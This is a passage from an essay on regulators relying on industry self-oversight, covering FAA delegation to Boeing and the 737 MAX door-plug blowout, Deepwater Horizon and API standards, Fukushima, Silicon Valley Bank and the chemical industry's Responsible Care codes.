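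The disclosure rule is the strongest of these because it applies regardless of how the manufacturer labels a system or rates its dangers. Under it, Boeing would have had to describe MCAS and report the redesign. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each knowing violation, no more than Boeing had risked owing Southwest on a single aircraft. A fine that small would hardly deter anyone, but the FAA can also refuse the type certificate, which would cost a manufacturer far more.

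The limit on delegation covers only features whose failure could be "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing had rated an MCAS fault in ordinary flight one level below "hazardous", and a similar misjudgement could keep a similar system outside the rule. The FAA may also delegate the work once it has validated the assumptions, so the rule would have helped with MCAS only if FAA engineers had questioned a pilot reaction time that their own guidance allowed.

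The ban on interference is narrow too. The Act defines interference as blatant or egregious behaviour, such as threats, or as giving engineers other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. A manager who keeps mentioning the delivery date probably isn't breaking the ban. Engineers must report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and sends the results to the FAA. But the Act also says the company must let its engineers talk to the agency directly, and that may protect them better than the penalty does.

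The Act partly corrected Congress's own earlier law. According to the US Code notes that CustomsMobile reproduces, it removed an instruction to the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's procedures manual. Congress had enacted that instruction on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash.

Two further provisions dealt with manufacturers as organisations rather than with any one design. The FAA had to make safety management systems compulsory for airliner manufacturers and convene an expert panel to judge whether Boeing's safety culture was good enough for delegated work. The safety management rule was due by early 2023 but came out in April 2024. The panel was due to convene in January 2021 but did not do so until March 2023.

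### What the expert panel found at Boeing

Congress created 24 seats on the panel for people from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other manufacturers. It also gave the panel the right to enter Boeing's premises and read unredacted records. A recommendation needed the support of at least 18 members. The panel interviewed more than 250 people, and the FAA published the panel's report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, on 26 February 2024.

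The report described a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Many employees knew little about the company's safety programme. Boeing had a confidential reporting channel called Speak Up, but staff doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The managers did not reliably enter these concerns in the safety system. Managers could also end up investigating reports from within their own chain of command, where they decided employees' pay.

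In 2021, Boeing separated the administration of its ODA unit from the design engineers and business units. The panel thought this reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not remove them, particularly when the company set salaries or decided whom to furlough first. Some engineers said they still answered in practice to their old supervisors. Those supervisors also took part in the annual audit of the engineers' work for the FAA.

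When the panel asked for evidence that these changes were working, Boeing could not supply any measurements. It counted how many employees had completed safety training but did not test whether they had learned anything.

The most uncomfortable finding for the FAA came from interviews with its own staff, who described cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's authorised engineers, without consulting either. House investigators had found the same thing in the dispute over the MAX's rudder cables. The panel did not say how often this happened or whether it had made any aircraft less safe. In its September 2024 statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

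### The door plug

By the time the panel reported, another MAX had failed in flight. On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737-9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug blew out of its side. The plug, about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, filled an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident page, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*.

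All four bolts that should have held the door plug in place were missing. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) explains why. On 18 September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets, but nobody made the required record. Someone closed it the next day, when none of the technicians who were supposed to do that job was at work. Without a record, Boeing's quality inspectors did not know that the plug needed inspecting. It then gradually moved upwards over a series of flights until it came off.

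The 2020 Act did little to prevent a mistake like this, because it dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs. *House Report 116-579* describes the purpose of an earlier version of the bill as reforming aircraft certification. The approved design of the 737-9 included the bolts, so an engineer checking it, however independent of Boeing, would not have known that workers had left them out of one aircraft.

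A safety management system might have helped, since it should cover the factory as well as design work. But the Act gave manufacturers until December 2024 to adopt one, so the system would not have been compulsory before the accident even if the FAA had issued its rule on time. The rule it eventually issued gives Boeing until May 2027. Boeing did have a voluntary system, which it had promised the FAA in a 2015 settlement. The FAA audited it once, in June 2021, and found nothing unsatisfactory.

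The Transportation Department's inspector general later found a large gap in that system. Boeing handled manufacturing faults in a separate quality system that did not feed into it (*FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, 2024). Making the system mandatory would therefore not have been enough, because the FAA would also have had to notice that it left out the factory's own findings.

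The accident cannot be blamed simply on delegation either. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in November 2019, so the FAA's own staff certified the Alaska aircraft before Boeing delivered it in October 2023. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, called the FAA the "absolute last barrier" (Fox Business, *NTSB blames Boeing, FAA in terrifying Alaska Airlines door blowout*), but its staff probably had little chance of spotting the fault, because by the end of production the cabin's interior panels would have hidden the place where the bolts belonged.

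### Whitaker's admission

Michael Whitaker had run the FAA for less than three months when the door plug blew out. On 13 June 2024 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that the agency "should have had much better visibility" into Boeing beforehand, FlightGlobal reported. He said the agency had been "too hands-off" and had favoured paperwork audits over inspections.

Like Dickson, Whitaker was mostly criticizing decisions made before he arrived. But Dickson had struggled to say what the FAA had done wrong, whereas Whitaker named a specific mistake he could correct.

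Cantwell, by then the committee's chair, said in *Cantwell Opening Remarks at Hearing With FAA Administrator* that the FAA had audited Boeing and its fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, 298 times in 2022 and 2023. A year before the accident, she had asked for a special audit of Boeing's production, but the acting administrator at the time replied that the existing audits made it unnecessary. The FAA did a special audit after the blowout. It took six weeks and, according to press reports Cantwell cited, found 97 failures to meet FAA standards at Boeing and 21 at Spirit. According to a memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024), the auditors also recorded 23 examples of employees who had not followed procedures or lacked proficiency.

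Whitaker's FAA made these changes, which it listed in *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) and which he described to another Senate panel that September in *Statement of Michael Whitaker* (2024):

- It grounded 171 aircraft the day after the accident, until airlines had inspected them.
- It barred Boeing from expanding MAX production, which meant a cap of 38 aircraft a month.
- It put more inspectors in Boeing's and Spirit's factories and added inspections at critical points in assembly.
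- It gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan for fixing its production, and senior officials then met the company every week to review progress.
- It made Boeing track measures of production quality, with limits that trigger corrective action when the company breaches them.

The FAA's production cap of 38 planes a month gave Boeing the clearest financial reason to improve, though it cost the company little at first because the factory was producing far fewer than that. The FAA raised the cap to 42 in October 2025.

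Whitaker told the senators that the new approach to oversight was permanent. An administrator cannot guarantee that, because a successor is free to move the inspectors again, and Whitaker left in January 2025.

### Why hundreds of audits missed the problem

The inspector general's October 2024 report suggests that more inspectors alone would not solve the problem, because the FAA did not know where in the factory to look.

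The FAA completed more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over the three financial years to September 2023, when its rules required only 54. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 separate processes, so even if each audit had covered a different one, 300 audits would have reached only about 4 per cent of them. With so few processes covered, the audits' effectiveness depends almost entirely on which ones the agency chooses.

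The inspector general found that FAA inspectors largely chose for themselves what to inspect. They tended to pick the kinds of work they knew and seldom came outside the weekday first shift, although some tasks took place only at other times. The FAA listed a process as audited only if an inspector had found a fault. Boeing had data on which areas and shifts at its 787 plant had to redo the most work, but the inspectors who assessed risk there did not ask for it.

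The FAA also struggled to recognise repeat violations. Its rules called for tougher action against them, but inspectors could not easily find them in its database and relied on memory. At least three times, the agency accepted an explanation that blamed recurring faults at a Boeing supplier on "institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset". It then approved changes to inspection procedures that did not address this mindset.

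Boeing reported about 63 per cent of the nearly 1,100 violations the FAA recorded in those three years. That could be a sign of honesty, which the FAA encourages by waiving penalties for companies that report violations promptly. But it also means the FAA learned of most known violations from the manufacturer. It would not have learned about work like the door plug job this way, because Boeing never recorded it.

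The NTSB came to a similar conclusion in June 2025. It blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers, and named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause. Boeing had repeatedly broken its own rules for removing parts, and the FAA had failed to make it correct the problem. The board told the agency to rebuild its tracking systems and keep audit records for longer than five years so inspectors could spot recurring problems. It also asked for another independent review of Boeing's safety culture, only 16 months after the last one. Board officials did say both Boeing and the FAA had improved since the accident, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025).

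Some of the 2020 Act's protections were also slow to work. The FAA did not issue instructions on reporting interference until September 2022. The inspector general examined 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had passed on and found that the FAA had closed only 14, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been open for more than 454 days on average. Such slow reviews give little help to an engineer under pressure to finish an aircraft within days.

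### Returning the certificates to Boeing

On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA had withdrawn that authority for the MAX in November 2019, after the two crashes, and for the 787 in February 2022, because of production faults. Press accounts often confuse what Boeing lost and when. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), for example, wrongly says the FAA revoked the authority after the door-plug accident.

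An airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The authority to issue it is separate from type certificates, which cover designs. Boeing's ODA unit existed throughout, and the FAA had taken back only the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for these two models.

FAA officials had tried once before to let Boeing issue the certificates again. They began a request in August 2023, five months before the blowout, and the official who drafted it said the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved. The inspector general checked this against the official's own data on the 737. The average number of problems per inspection had risen by nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023, or 0.091 a month. More thorough inspections would also find more problems, so the data don't prove that quality was falling, but they don't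 support the claim that it was improving. For the 787, the FAA had done only three inspections. The managers behind the request also did not know about the open investigations into undue pressure. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when the door plug came off.

The FAA was more careful on its second attempt. It renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June 2025. From 29 September, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks, which the FAA (2025) said would free inspectors to watch earlier stages of production. When it announced the full return of authority to issue certificates to Boeing, the FAA (2026) said it had seen "comparable production quality findings" over the previous eight months, whichever side issued the certificates.

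Alternating weeks between Boeing's inspectors and the government's is a sensible way to test whether Boeing's are more lenient, and the FAA had no such comparison in 2023. Both groups inspect aircraft from the same factories at almost the same time, so a gradual change in quality should affect both equally. If Boeing's inspectors were ignoring faults, they should have reported fewer than the government's did.

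But the comparison can't detect faults that both groups miss, and the missing bolts were such a fault. It is also weak evidence about rare faults. Suppose a fault as serious as the missing bolts affects one aircraft in 500, and Boeing certified 200 aircraft during the trial (both figures are invented). There would be about a two-in-three chance that none of the 200 had the fault, and the results would then look the same as if the danger did not exist.

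Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and its staff had a strong reason to be strict while the company was trying to win the authority back. If Boeing knew the schedule in advance, it could have steered difficult aircraft into particular weeks. There is no evidence that it did, but random assignment would have prevented it. The FAA's announcement didn't give the number of aircraft, the faults each side found or how close the figures had to be to count as comparable. Publishing these details could settle some of the doubts.

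The inspector general had already complained about the missing threshold. In 2024 the FAA told his auditors that it had criteria for returning the authority, but it could not produce them when they asked. The agency agreed to all 16 of his recommendations, according to FLYING's *DOT Audit*. In *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, Senator Tammy Duckworth, who chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, accused the agency of trying to recreate the permissive policies that had allowed Boeing to sell flawed aircraft.

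FAA managers told the inspector general that Boeing's authorised employees are most likely to face pressure at the final inspection, because the certificate is the last step before delivery. In September 2025, shortly before the alternating weeks began, the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the blowout. One allegation was that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the ODA unit to sign off a MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not comply.

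The FAA's best argument for letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again is that its own inspectors can do more good elsewhere. Bryan Bedford, who succeeded Whitaker, said they would spend more time finding risks earlier in manufacturing. The door plug case supports this argument. An inspector on the factory floor in September 2023 could have seen the empty bolt holes, while the FAA employee who issued the certificate weeks later probably could not. But the gain depends on the agency sending those inspectors to the factory floor and telling them where to look. By mid-2028, the FAA has to decide whether to renew Boeing's ODA again.

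## Accepting the industry's standards and emergency plans: offshore drilling and Japanese nuclear power

The FAA depended on Boeing for information, but once an aircraft is in service, thousands of flights test whether the manufacturer was right. Regulators of oil wells and nuclear plants also have to judge preparations for emergencies that may not happen for decades. In the Gulf of Mexico and Japan, they took many of their safety standards from the industry and accepted its assurances that it was ready for a disaster.

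### Drilling rules from a trade association

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that had drilled it. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for 87 days. The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced the safety rules.

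Many of those rules came from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association. API has written nearly 700 standards and recommended practices since 1924, according to *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (2023). The MMS made some of them binding through *incorporation by reference*, in which a regulation names a private standard without reprinting it. By 2010 the offshore rules included nearly 100 API standards, according to SEJ's *U.S. Agency Lets Oil Industry Write Offshore Drilling Rules*.

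American regulators often adopt industry standards. A 2016 American Bar Association report, which the watchdog group POGO cites in *Interior Dept. Gives Rules Drafted by Oil Industry Force of Law*, counted thousands of such standards in federal regulations, on subjects including toys and food additives. The practice saves the government from duplicating work that specialists have done. A review of agency records and industry performance in Resources for the Future's *Managing Environmental, Health, and Safety Risks* found that such standards do not in themselves appear to compromise safety. Much depends on whether people from outside the industry help to write them and whether the agency gets an independent review before adopting them.

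API had more influence over a rule that the MMS failed to adopt. In 1991 the agency began drafting a rule requiring every offshore operator to have a safety management programme. API asked it to wait while the industry wrote its own standard. The MMS agreed and joined API's committee, which published "Recommended Practice 75" as voluntary guidance in 1993. The first edition did not cover drilling rigs, as the campaign group Oil Change International notes in *API is Compromised Says Deepwater Report*. The MMS kept trying to introduce a compulsory system until 2009 without success, according to *Organizational Responses*.

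European regulators relied less on the industry's goodwill, and Britain had required a similar system for almost two decades by the time of the spill. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked. Weaver reports in the *Houston Journal of International Law* that the national commission on the spill thought differences in regulation were the most likely explanation. But most of those deaths did not involve blowouts, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the risk of a disaster like Macondo.

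The commission, which President Obama set up a month after the explosion, published its report in January 2011. It blamed the companies' poor management and judgement first, but also found that the MMS had left many critical drilling decisions to them without review. One of these decisions concerned the negative-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether fluid leaks in past the cement. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon misread the result, which contributed heavily to the blowout. In a passage reposted by a law blog as *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011), the commission pointed out that MMS rules neither required the test nor explained how to do it. The rules also had no detailed requirements for testing the cement.

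The crew did perform the test, so requiring it would not have made a difference by itself. A compulsory procedure that defined a failed result might have helped, because the workers would have found it harder to explain away the pressure they saw.

The final safeguard was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should have sealed the well. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that several reports before the accident had documented weaknesses in these devices. They concluded that both the industry and the government had "misplaced trust" in the preventer as a fail-safe.

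### What BP's response plan got wrong

Before drilling, BP had to give the MMS a spill response plan, in which it claimed that private response companies could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. That was almost ten times the highest estimate of the later flow from Macondo, according to *BP's Role*, IADC's archived copy of the commission's web report. Yet the spill quickly overwhelmed those companies.

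The plan covered collecting oil, but BP also had to stop the leak. Its only tested way to do that was to drill a relief well, which meets the damaged well deep underground so that engineers can plug it. Drilling one takes months, so BP had to design and adapt other equipment while the oil was escaping.

The MMS could have found some problems just by reading the plans carefully. Five large oil companies had hired the same small Texas contractor, and their plans each ran to more than 500 pages and shared much of the same wording. Three plans gave a phone number for a marine scientist who had died in 2005. Four discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. The MMS approved all five (Mufson and Eilperin, 2010, *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place*, Washington Post).

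The walruses attracted most of the ridicule, but the plan's omissions were more dangerous. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Remember the Gulf Walrus! One Big Lesson from the BP Oil Spill*, the plan did not cover a failed blowout preventer or oil reaching the coast. Because the companies used the same contractor, the MMS also had no independent plans to compare. If it had received five, their estimates of how much oil ships could recover might have differed, and an official could have asked why.

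The government was no better prepared. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes the commission's staff as saying that the MMS had at most four or five employees in Houston overseeing BP's attempts to stop the leak. One of them compared the job to standing in a hurricane.

### Obama's explanation

Obama had announced an expansion of offshore drilling weeks before the explosion. In his opening remarks at his press conference on 27 May, he said that the industry had "effectively been allowed to regulate themselves". When a reporter asked whether he regretted the expansion, he said he still thought the country needed domestic oil, but he had been wrong in his "belief that the oil companies had their act together" for the worst case.

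In the White House transcript, Obama denied that he had simply taken the companies' word. He said he had treated years of deepwater drilling in the Gulf without an accident like this one as evidence that the safeguards worked. He later suggested that faster reform of the MMS might not have helped. Technical staff could still have examined BP's plans, seen that they met industry standards and that there had been no such accident in 15 years, and told the company to go ahead.

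This was partly a defence of his administration, and it is too generous to the reviewers, who should at least have noticed the reference to walruses. But it shows a real weakness in relying on the industry's standards. Even an honest official who checks a plan against those standards will miss any danger they leave out.

Obama also conceded that his administration should have pushed BP sooner during the spill to release pictures from its camera at the well. An early estimate of the leak, 5,000 barrels a day, relied on satellite images, even though BP already had the camera in place. The camera's pictures later helped experts reach much higher figures.

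### Japan's missing guidelines

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). A tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. Without power, the cooling systems failed, and three of the six reactors melted down. Engineers call a loss of both outside power and backup generators a *station blackout*.

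Two public bodies shared responsibility for preventing this. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency regulated the plants, but it belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which Haruki Madarame led from 2010, wrote safety guidelines and reviewed the agency's work.

Madarame told a parliamentary committee on 15 February 2012 that his commission's guidelines did not bind the utilities. The guidelines contained no measures against tsunamis and assumed that plants did not need to prepare for a long station blackout, The Japan Times reported. So a utility could follow every guideline and still have no plan for what happened at Fukushima. Madarame also said that utility engineers had never seriously considered the damage a long power failure could do, according to Voice of America.

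*Japan Ignored Nuclear Risks, Official Says* (Tabuchi, 2012), a New York Times report, calls Madarame's testimony "surprisingly frank". According to Eco-Business, he described a "vicious cycle" in which utilities cited the approval of their own cheap standards as a reason to do nothing more. Officials had meant the standards as a minimum, but the utilities treated them as the most that anyone could ask. The inspections were no substitute for stronger standards, because they used techniques that Madarame told the committee were "from 30 years ago", according to AP.

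The parliamentary inquiry that reported that July supported much of Madarame's account, though he had reason to spread the blame. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012) called the disaster man-made and attributed it to collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. A later private review, by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), quotes the inquiry's finding that TEPCO had a large influence on its regulators but ultimately passed responsibility to them. This resembles the cycle Madarame described, in which a company shapes a rule and then uses it to avoid responsibility. The inquiry also found that Madarame's own commission had been too weak and too close to the industry.

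The inquiry also found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cut off all its power. They had enough information to act before an accident forced them to.

### Why weak plans survive

People who handle common emergencies find out quickly when a plan is bad. The American oil spill response system dealt effectively with about 1,500 incidents a year, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Report on Response to BP Spill*. But that record did not show whether anyone could handle an uncontrolled deepwater well. Companies and the government could therefore cut their investment in preparedness for years without visible harm, and the Coast Guard's reviewers found that both had done so over the previous decade.

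Nobody finds out whether a plan for a rare disaster works until the disaster happens. A company that skimps on the plan saves money immediately, and the official who approves it probably won't see it fail. The usual argument for trusting aircraft makers, that crashes soon expose their mistakes, does not apply to these plans.

A long record without accidents can make an emergency plan look better than it is. Obama asked at his press conference whether a blowout like Macondo might happen once in a thousand times, once in 5,000 or once in a million. Suppose companies had drilled 1,500 deepwater wells (an invented figure) without such an accident, and each well carried the same independent risk.

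| True chance of a major blowout at each well | Chance of drilling 1,500 wells without one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 74% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% |

A clean record would be unsurprising even if the danger were 200 times greater than the companies believed. It also could not show whether the response plan worked, because nobody would have used the plan in 1,500 safe wells. Likewise, a clean record cannot show whether an AI developer's safety framework would work in an emergency no company has yet faced.

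Regulators can get some feedback earlier by running drills. *Oil Spill Response Exercises Exposed Serious Vulnerabilities*, by the watchdog POGO, describes unannounced exercises that federal officials later held with offshore companies. Some managers let the emergency call go to voicemail because they took it for spam. Shallow water interfered with one company's containment equipment, and another company could not use its underwater robot to operate a blowout preventer during a simulated power cut.

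Officials were unlikely to find these faults by reading a plan. But a drill cannot reproduce a full blowout a mile under the sea, so regulators also need to test the individual assumptions behind a company's claims. To check BP's figure of 500,000 barrels a day, for example, they could have measured how much oil one ship recovered in rough water and counted how many ships would arrive in the first week.

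### Offshore reforms and the 2026 merger

The Interior Department broke up the MMS in 2010 and 2011. One office took over revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over inspections. The department did this so that officials who enforced drilling rules would not answer to managers who wanted more drilling.

In October 2010 the department also made safety management systems compulsory, 19 years after the MMS had first tried to. The new rule turned API's Recommended Practice 75 into law. In 2013 the department began requiring audits by accredited outsiders, and it later approved the Center for Offshore Safety, which API had founded, to accredit them. The national commission had thought that lobbying compromised API's work on safety standards, and had proposed a separate safety institute modelled partly on the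 US nuclear industry's peer-review body. Even so, the government could now penalise companies that ignored the standard.

A 2016 rule set stricter requirements for controlling wells and maintaining blowout preventers. The first Trump administration loosened it in May 2019 to remove what it considered unnecessary burdens. Among other changes, operators still had to hire independent organisations to verify the equipment, but those organisations no longer needed government approval. The revision also gave another API document the force of law, according to POGO's *Interior's Rollback Includes Surprise Gift to Oil Industry*. The Biden administration tightened parts of the rule again in 2023.

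Leasing and safety are no longer split between two bureaus. The Department of the Interior (2026) announced in April that it would recombine them, and on 10 July Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating the Marine Minerals Administration. Revenue collection remains separate. In the order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Burgum argued that reviews of Deepwater Horizon had mainly blamed companies' operational failures rather than how the MMS was organised. He also said that compulsory safety management and independent verification remain in force.

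Burgum has a point about the accident itself, because a separate safety bureau with the same rules would still not have required a negative-pressure test. But the national commission considered the causes systemic and called for reform of both industry and government. It traced the weak oversight to resistance from the industry, members of Congress and several administrations. A separate bureau gave safety officials some protection from that pressure. The order gives one director responsibility for both enforcing safety and advancing the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, which recreates part of the old conflict.

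Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators have warned the merger could weaken oversight. Democratic lawmakers asked GAO, Congress's auditor, to examine it. The administration has proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 per cent, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from the Office of Rep. Huffman. Under the order, the new director must expand and modernise the inspection programme, which would be difficult after such a cut.

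On 3 August the merged agency proposed easing the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The changes cover response plans, containment equipment and the requirement to have a relief-well rig available, according to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*. The department says that technology has improved and that it could still impose extra conditions on individual projects. The relief rig matters because in 2010 drilling a relief well was the only tested way to stop a deepwater blowout, and Arctic ice can shorten the time available to drill one.

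### Japan's new regulator

Japan replaced both of its old safety bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. The new regulator came under the environment ministry, separate from the officials who promoted nuclear power. It required protection against tsunamis and long blackouts, and existing plants had to meet the new rules before restarting. In November 2024 it rejected a restart application for the first time, because the operator of the reactor, at Tsuruga, could not rule out an active fault beneath it.

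Tsuyoshi Shiina, who worked for the parliamentary inquiry, thinks the new rules repeat part of the old mistake. In International House of Japan's *Conclusion* (2026), he calls them "homework style" regulation, because the authority sets tasks and treats a plant that completes them as safe. He says American nuclear rules instead set the goal of protecting residents and let the operator decide how to achieve it. The American approach could encourage companies to look for dangers the regulator has not thought of, but it would also make safety depend more on the operator's judgement, which Japan trusted too much before 2011.

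## What the admissions prove, and where self-regulation has worked

Greenspan, Madarame and the others all spoke after something had gone badly wrong. Nobody summons a regulator to explain an arrangement that worked, so a collection of admissions covers only failures and can't by itself show that letting firms police themselves causes disasters.

To learn whether self-regulation is more dangerous than close supervision, one has to compare failure rates, which means also counting the industries that had no disaster. Suppose a country has 100 industries that largely regulate themselves and 100 that public agencies supervise closely, and five in each group have a disaster over 20 years. Someone who collected admissions about self-regulation might find five, even though the two approaches were equally safe.

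Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators who search an agency's files after a disaster nearly always find a warning. They seldom search the files on firms that survived, which may contain just as many warnings. If 20 banks out of 100 have fast-growing mortgage holdings and one of the 20 fails, that warning sign was misleading 19 times out of 20. Acting on it might still have been sensible, since making a bank hold more capital costs much less than a collapse. Estimates written before the disaster are better evidence, because hindsight can't have influenced them. One example is the FAA's forecast of about 15 more MAX crashes, which its staff made three months before the second crash.

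Officials have their own reasons to blame a system of regulation. For Cox, faulting the SEC's legal powers was more comfortable than saying that the agency had the power and didn't use it. Dickson and Whitaker were mostly criticising their predecessors.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Direct supervision fails too, and officials make similar admissions about it. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it disclosed that it had sold some of them at a loss. Depositors withdrew about $42 billion the next day, and the bank failed the day after. The Federal Reserve was the main federal supervisor of both the bank and its holding company, so it had the kind of authority that Cox had wanted over investment banks.

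Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. In its April summary, the Federal Reserve (2023) first blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks. But its own supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and they did not do enough to get the weaknesses they found fixed. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for its peers. Barr said that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*).

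Barr's admission is as plain as Whitaker's, but it concerns public officials who had legal authority, access to the bank's books and a list of its faults. Greenspan's admission does not prove that self-regulation fails in general, any more than Barr's proves that public supervision does.

Barr had his own motives for blaming earlier policy. The review also faulted changes adopted in 2019, which exempted all but the biggest banks from the strictest scrutiny, and KQED points out that Barr had replaced Randal Quarles, the official who oversaw them. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* accepted what the review said about the bank's managers and supervisors, but blamed the rest on inflation and the Federal Reserve's tightening of credit rather than on the 2018 law behind the changes. Both explanations can be true, because rising interest rates caused the losses and supervisors are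 supposed to check whether a bank can survive rising rates.

Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's concession that stricter rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure", although they would probably have made the bank more resilient. The review's claim that supervisors had become less assertive is harder to test than a claim about a rule change, because the evidence is mainly what staff remember. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the review's most interesting conclusions its "most nebulous".

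If Barr was right about the change in attitude, the bank's case is a better example of an agency that had the powers it needed but was reluctant to use them than of strict regulation failing. Legal authority was clearly not enough, but nothing in the episode suggests that lighter supervision would have made the bank safer.

### What an admission adds

Some admissions are still good evidence. The test is how much likelier a person would be to make the statement if it were true than if it were false. Suppose someone begins by thinking it equally likely that reliance on an industry did or did not contribute to a disaster, and then hears one of two officials admit that it did. (All the probabilities are invented.)

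| Who makes the admission | Chance of admitting it if reliance contributed | Chance of admitting it if reliance did not | Probability that reliance contributed, after the admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official who had championed the arrangement | 20% | 2% | 91% |
| A successor who wants more power | 80% | 40% | 67% |

Champions of self-regulation seldom admit its flaws, but they would hardly ever do so falsely, so their admissions are stronger evidence than the same criticism from opponents. Greenspan damaged his own reputation by conceding a flaw in his theory. He later retreated from that concession, but the retreat is weaker evidence because it served his interests.

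An admission can also reveal what a regulator was thinking. Sants, for example, could explain why the FSA had not questioned banks' strategies, while outsiders could only have inferred the reasons. But even a sincere official is a poor judge of what would have happened under a different regulatory arrangement. Finding that out requires comparing firms under different rules.

### A code without penalties

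In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's reputation was already falling, and the share of the public with a favourable view of it dropped from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt.

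*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little the codes demanded. They contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much a company should cut its pollution. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, with no outside check required. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company for ignoring the codes but had never done so.

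Such a programme might work without penalties, because executives who meet regularly can embarrass laggards, and companies with good methods can teach them to others. But *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses reasons to expect it to fail: adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding. Polluting companies have the most to gain from looking respectable, so they may be the keenest to join. Once they are members, they can benefit from the reputation that others earn without improving their own practices.

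King and Lenox tested this on 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, using data from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and they owned roughly a third of the facilities. American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so the two researchers did not need the association's self-assessments. (The factories still measured or estimated the emissions themselves.)

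They first weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it was. If the law required a company to report a spill of just one pound of a chemical, each pound emitted counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of a chemical with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then estimated what a facility of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit that year, and subtracted this from what it did emit:

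$$\text{relative emissions} = \text{actual emissions} - \text{expected emissions}$$

A positive score meant a plant was dirtier than comparable plants. Members of Responsible Care had worse scores than non-members when the programme began, and their scores improved more slowly afterwards. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period and improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme.

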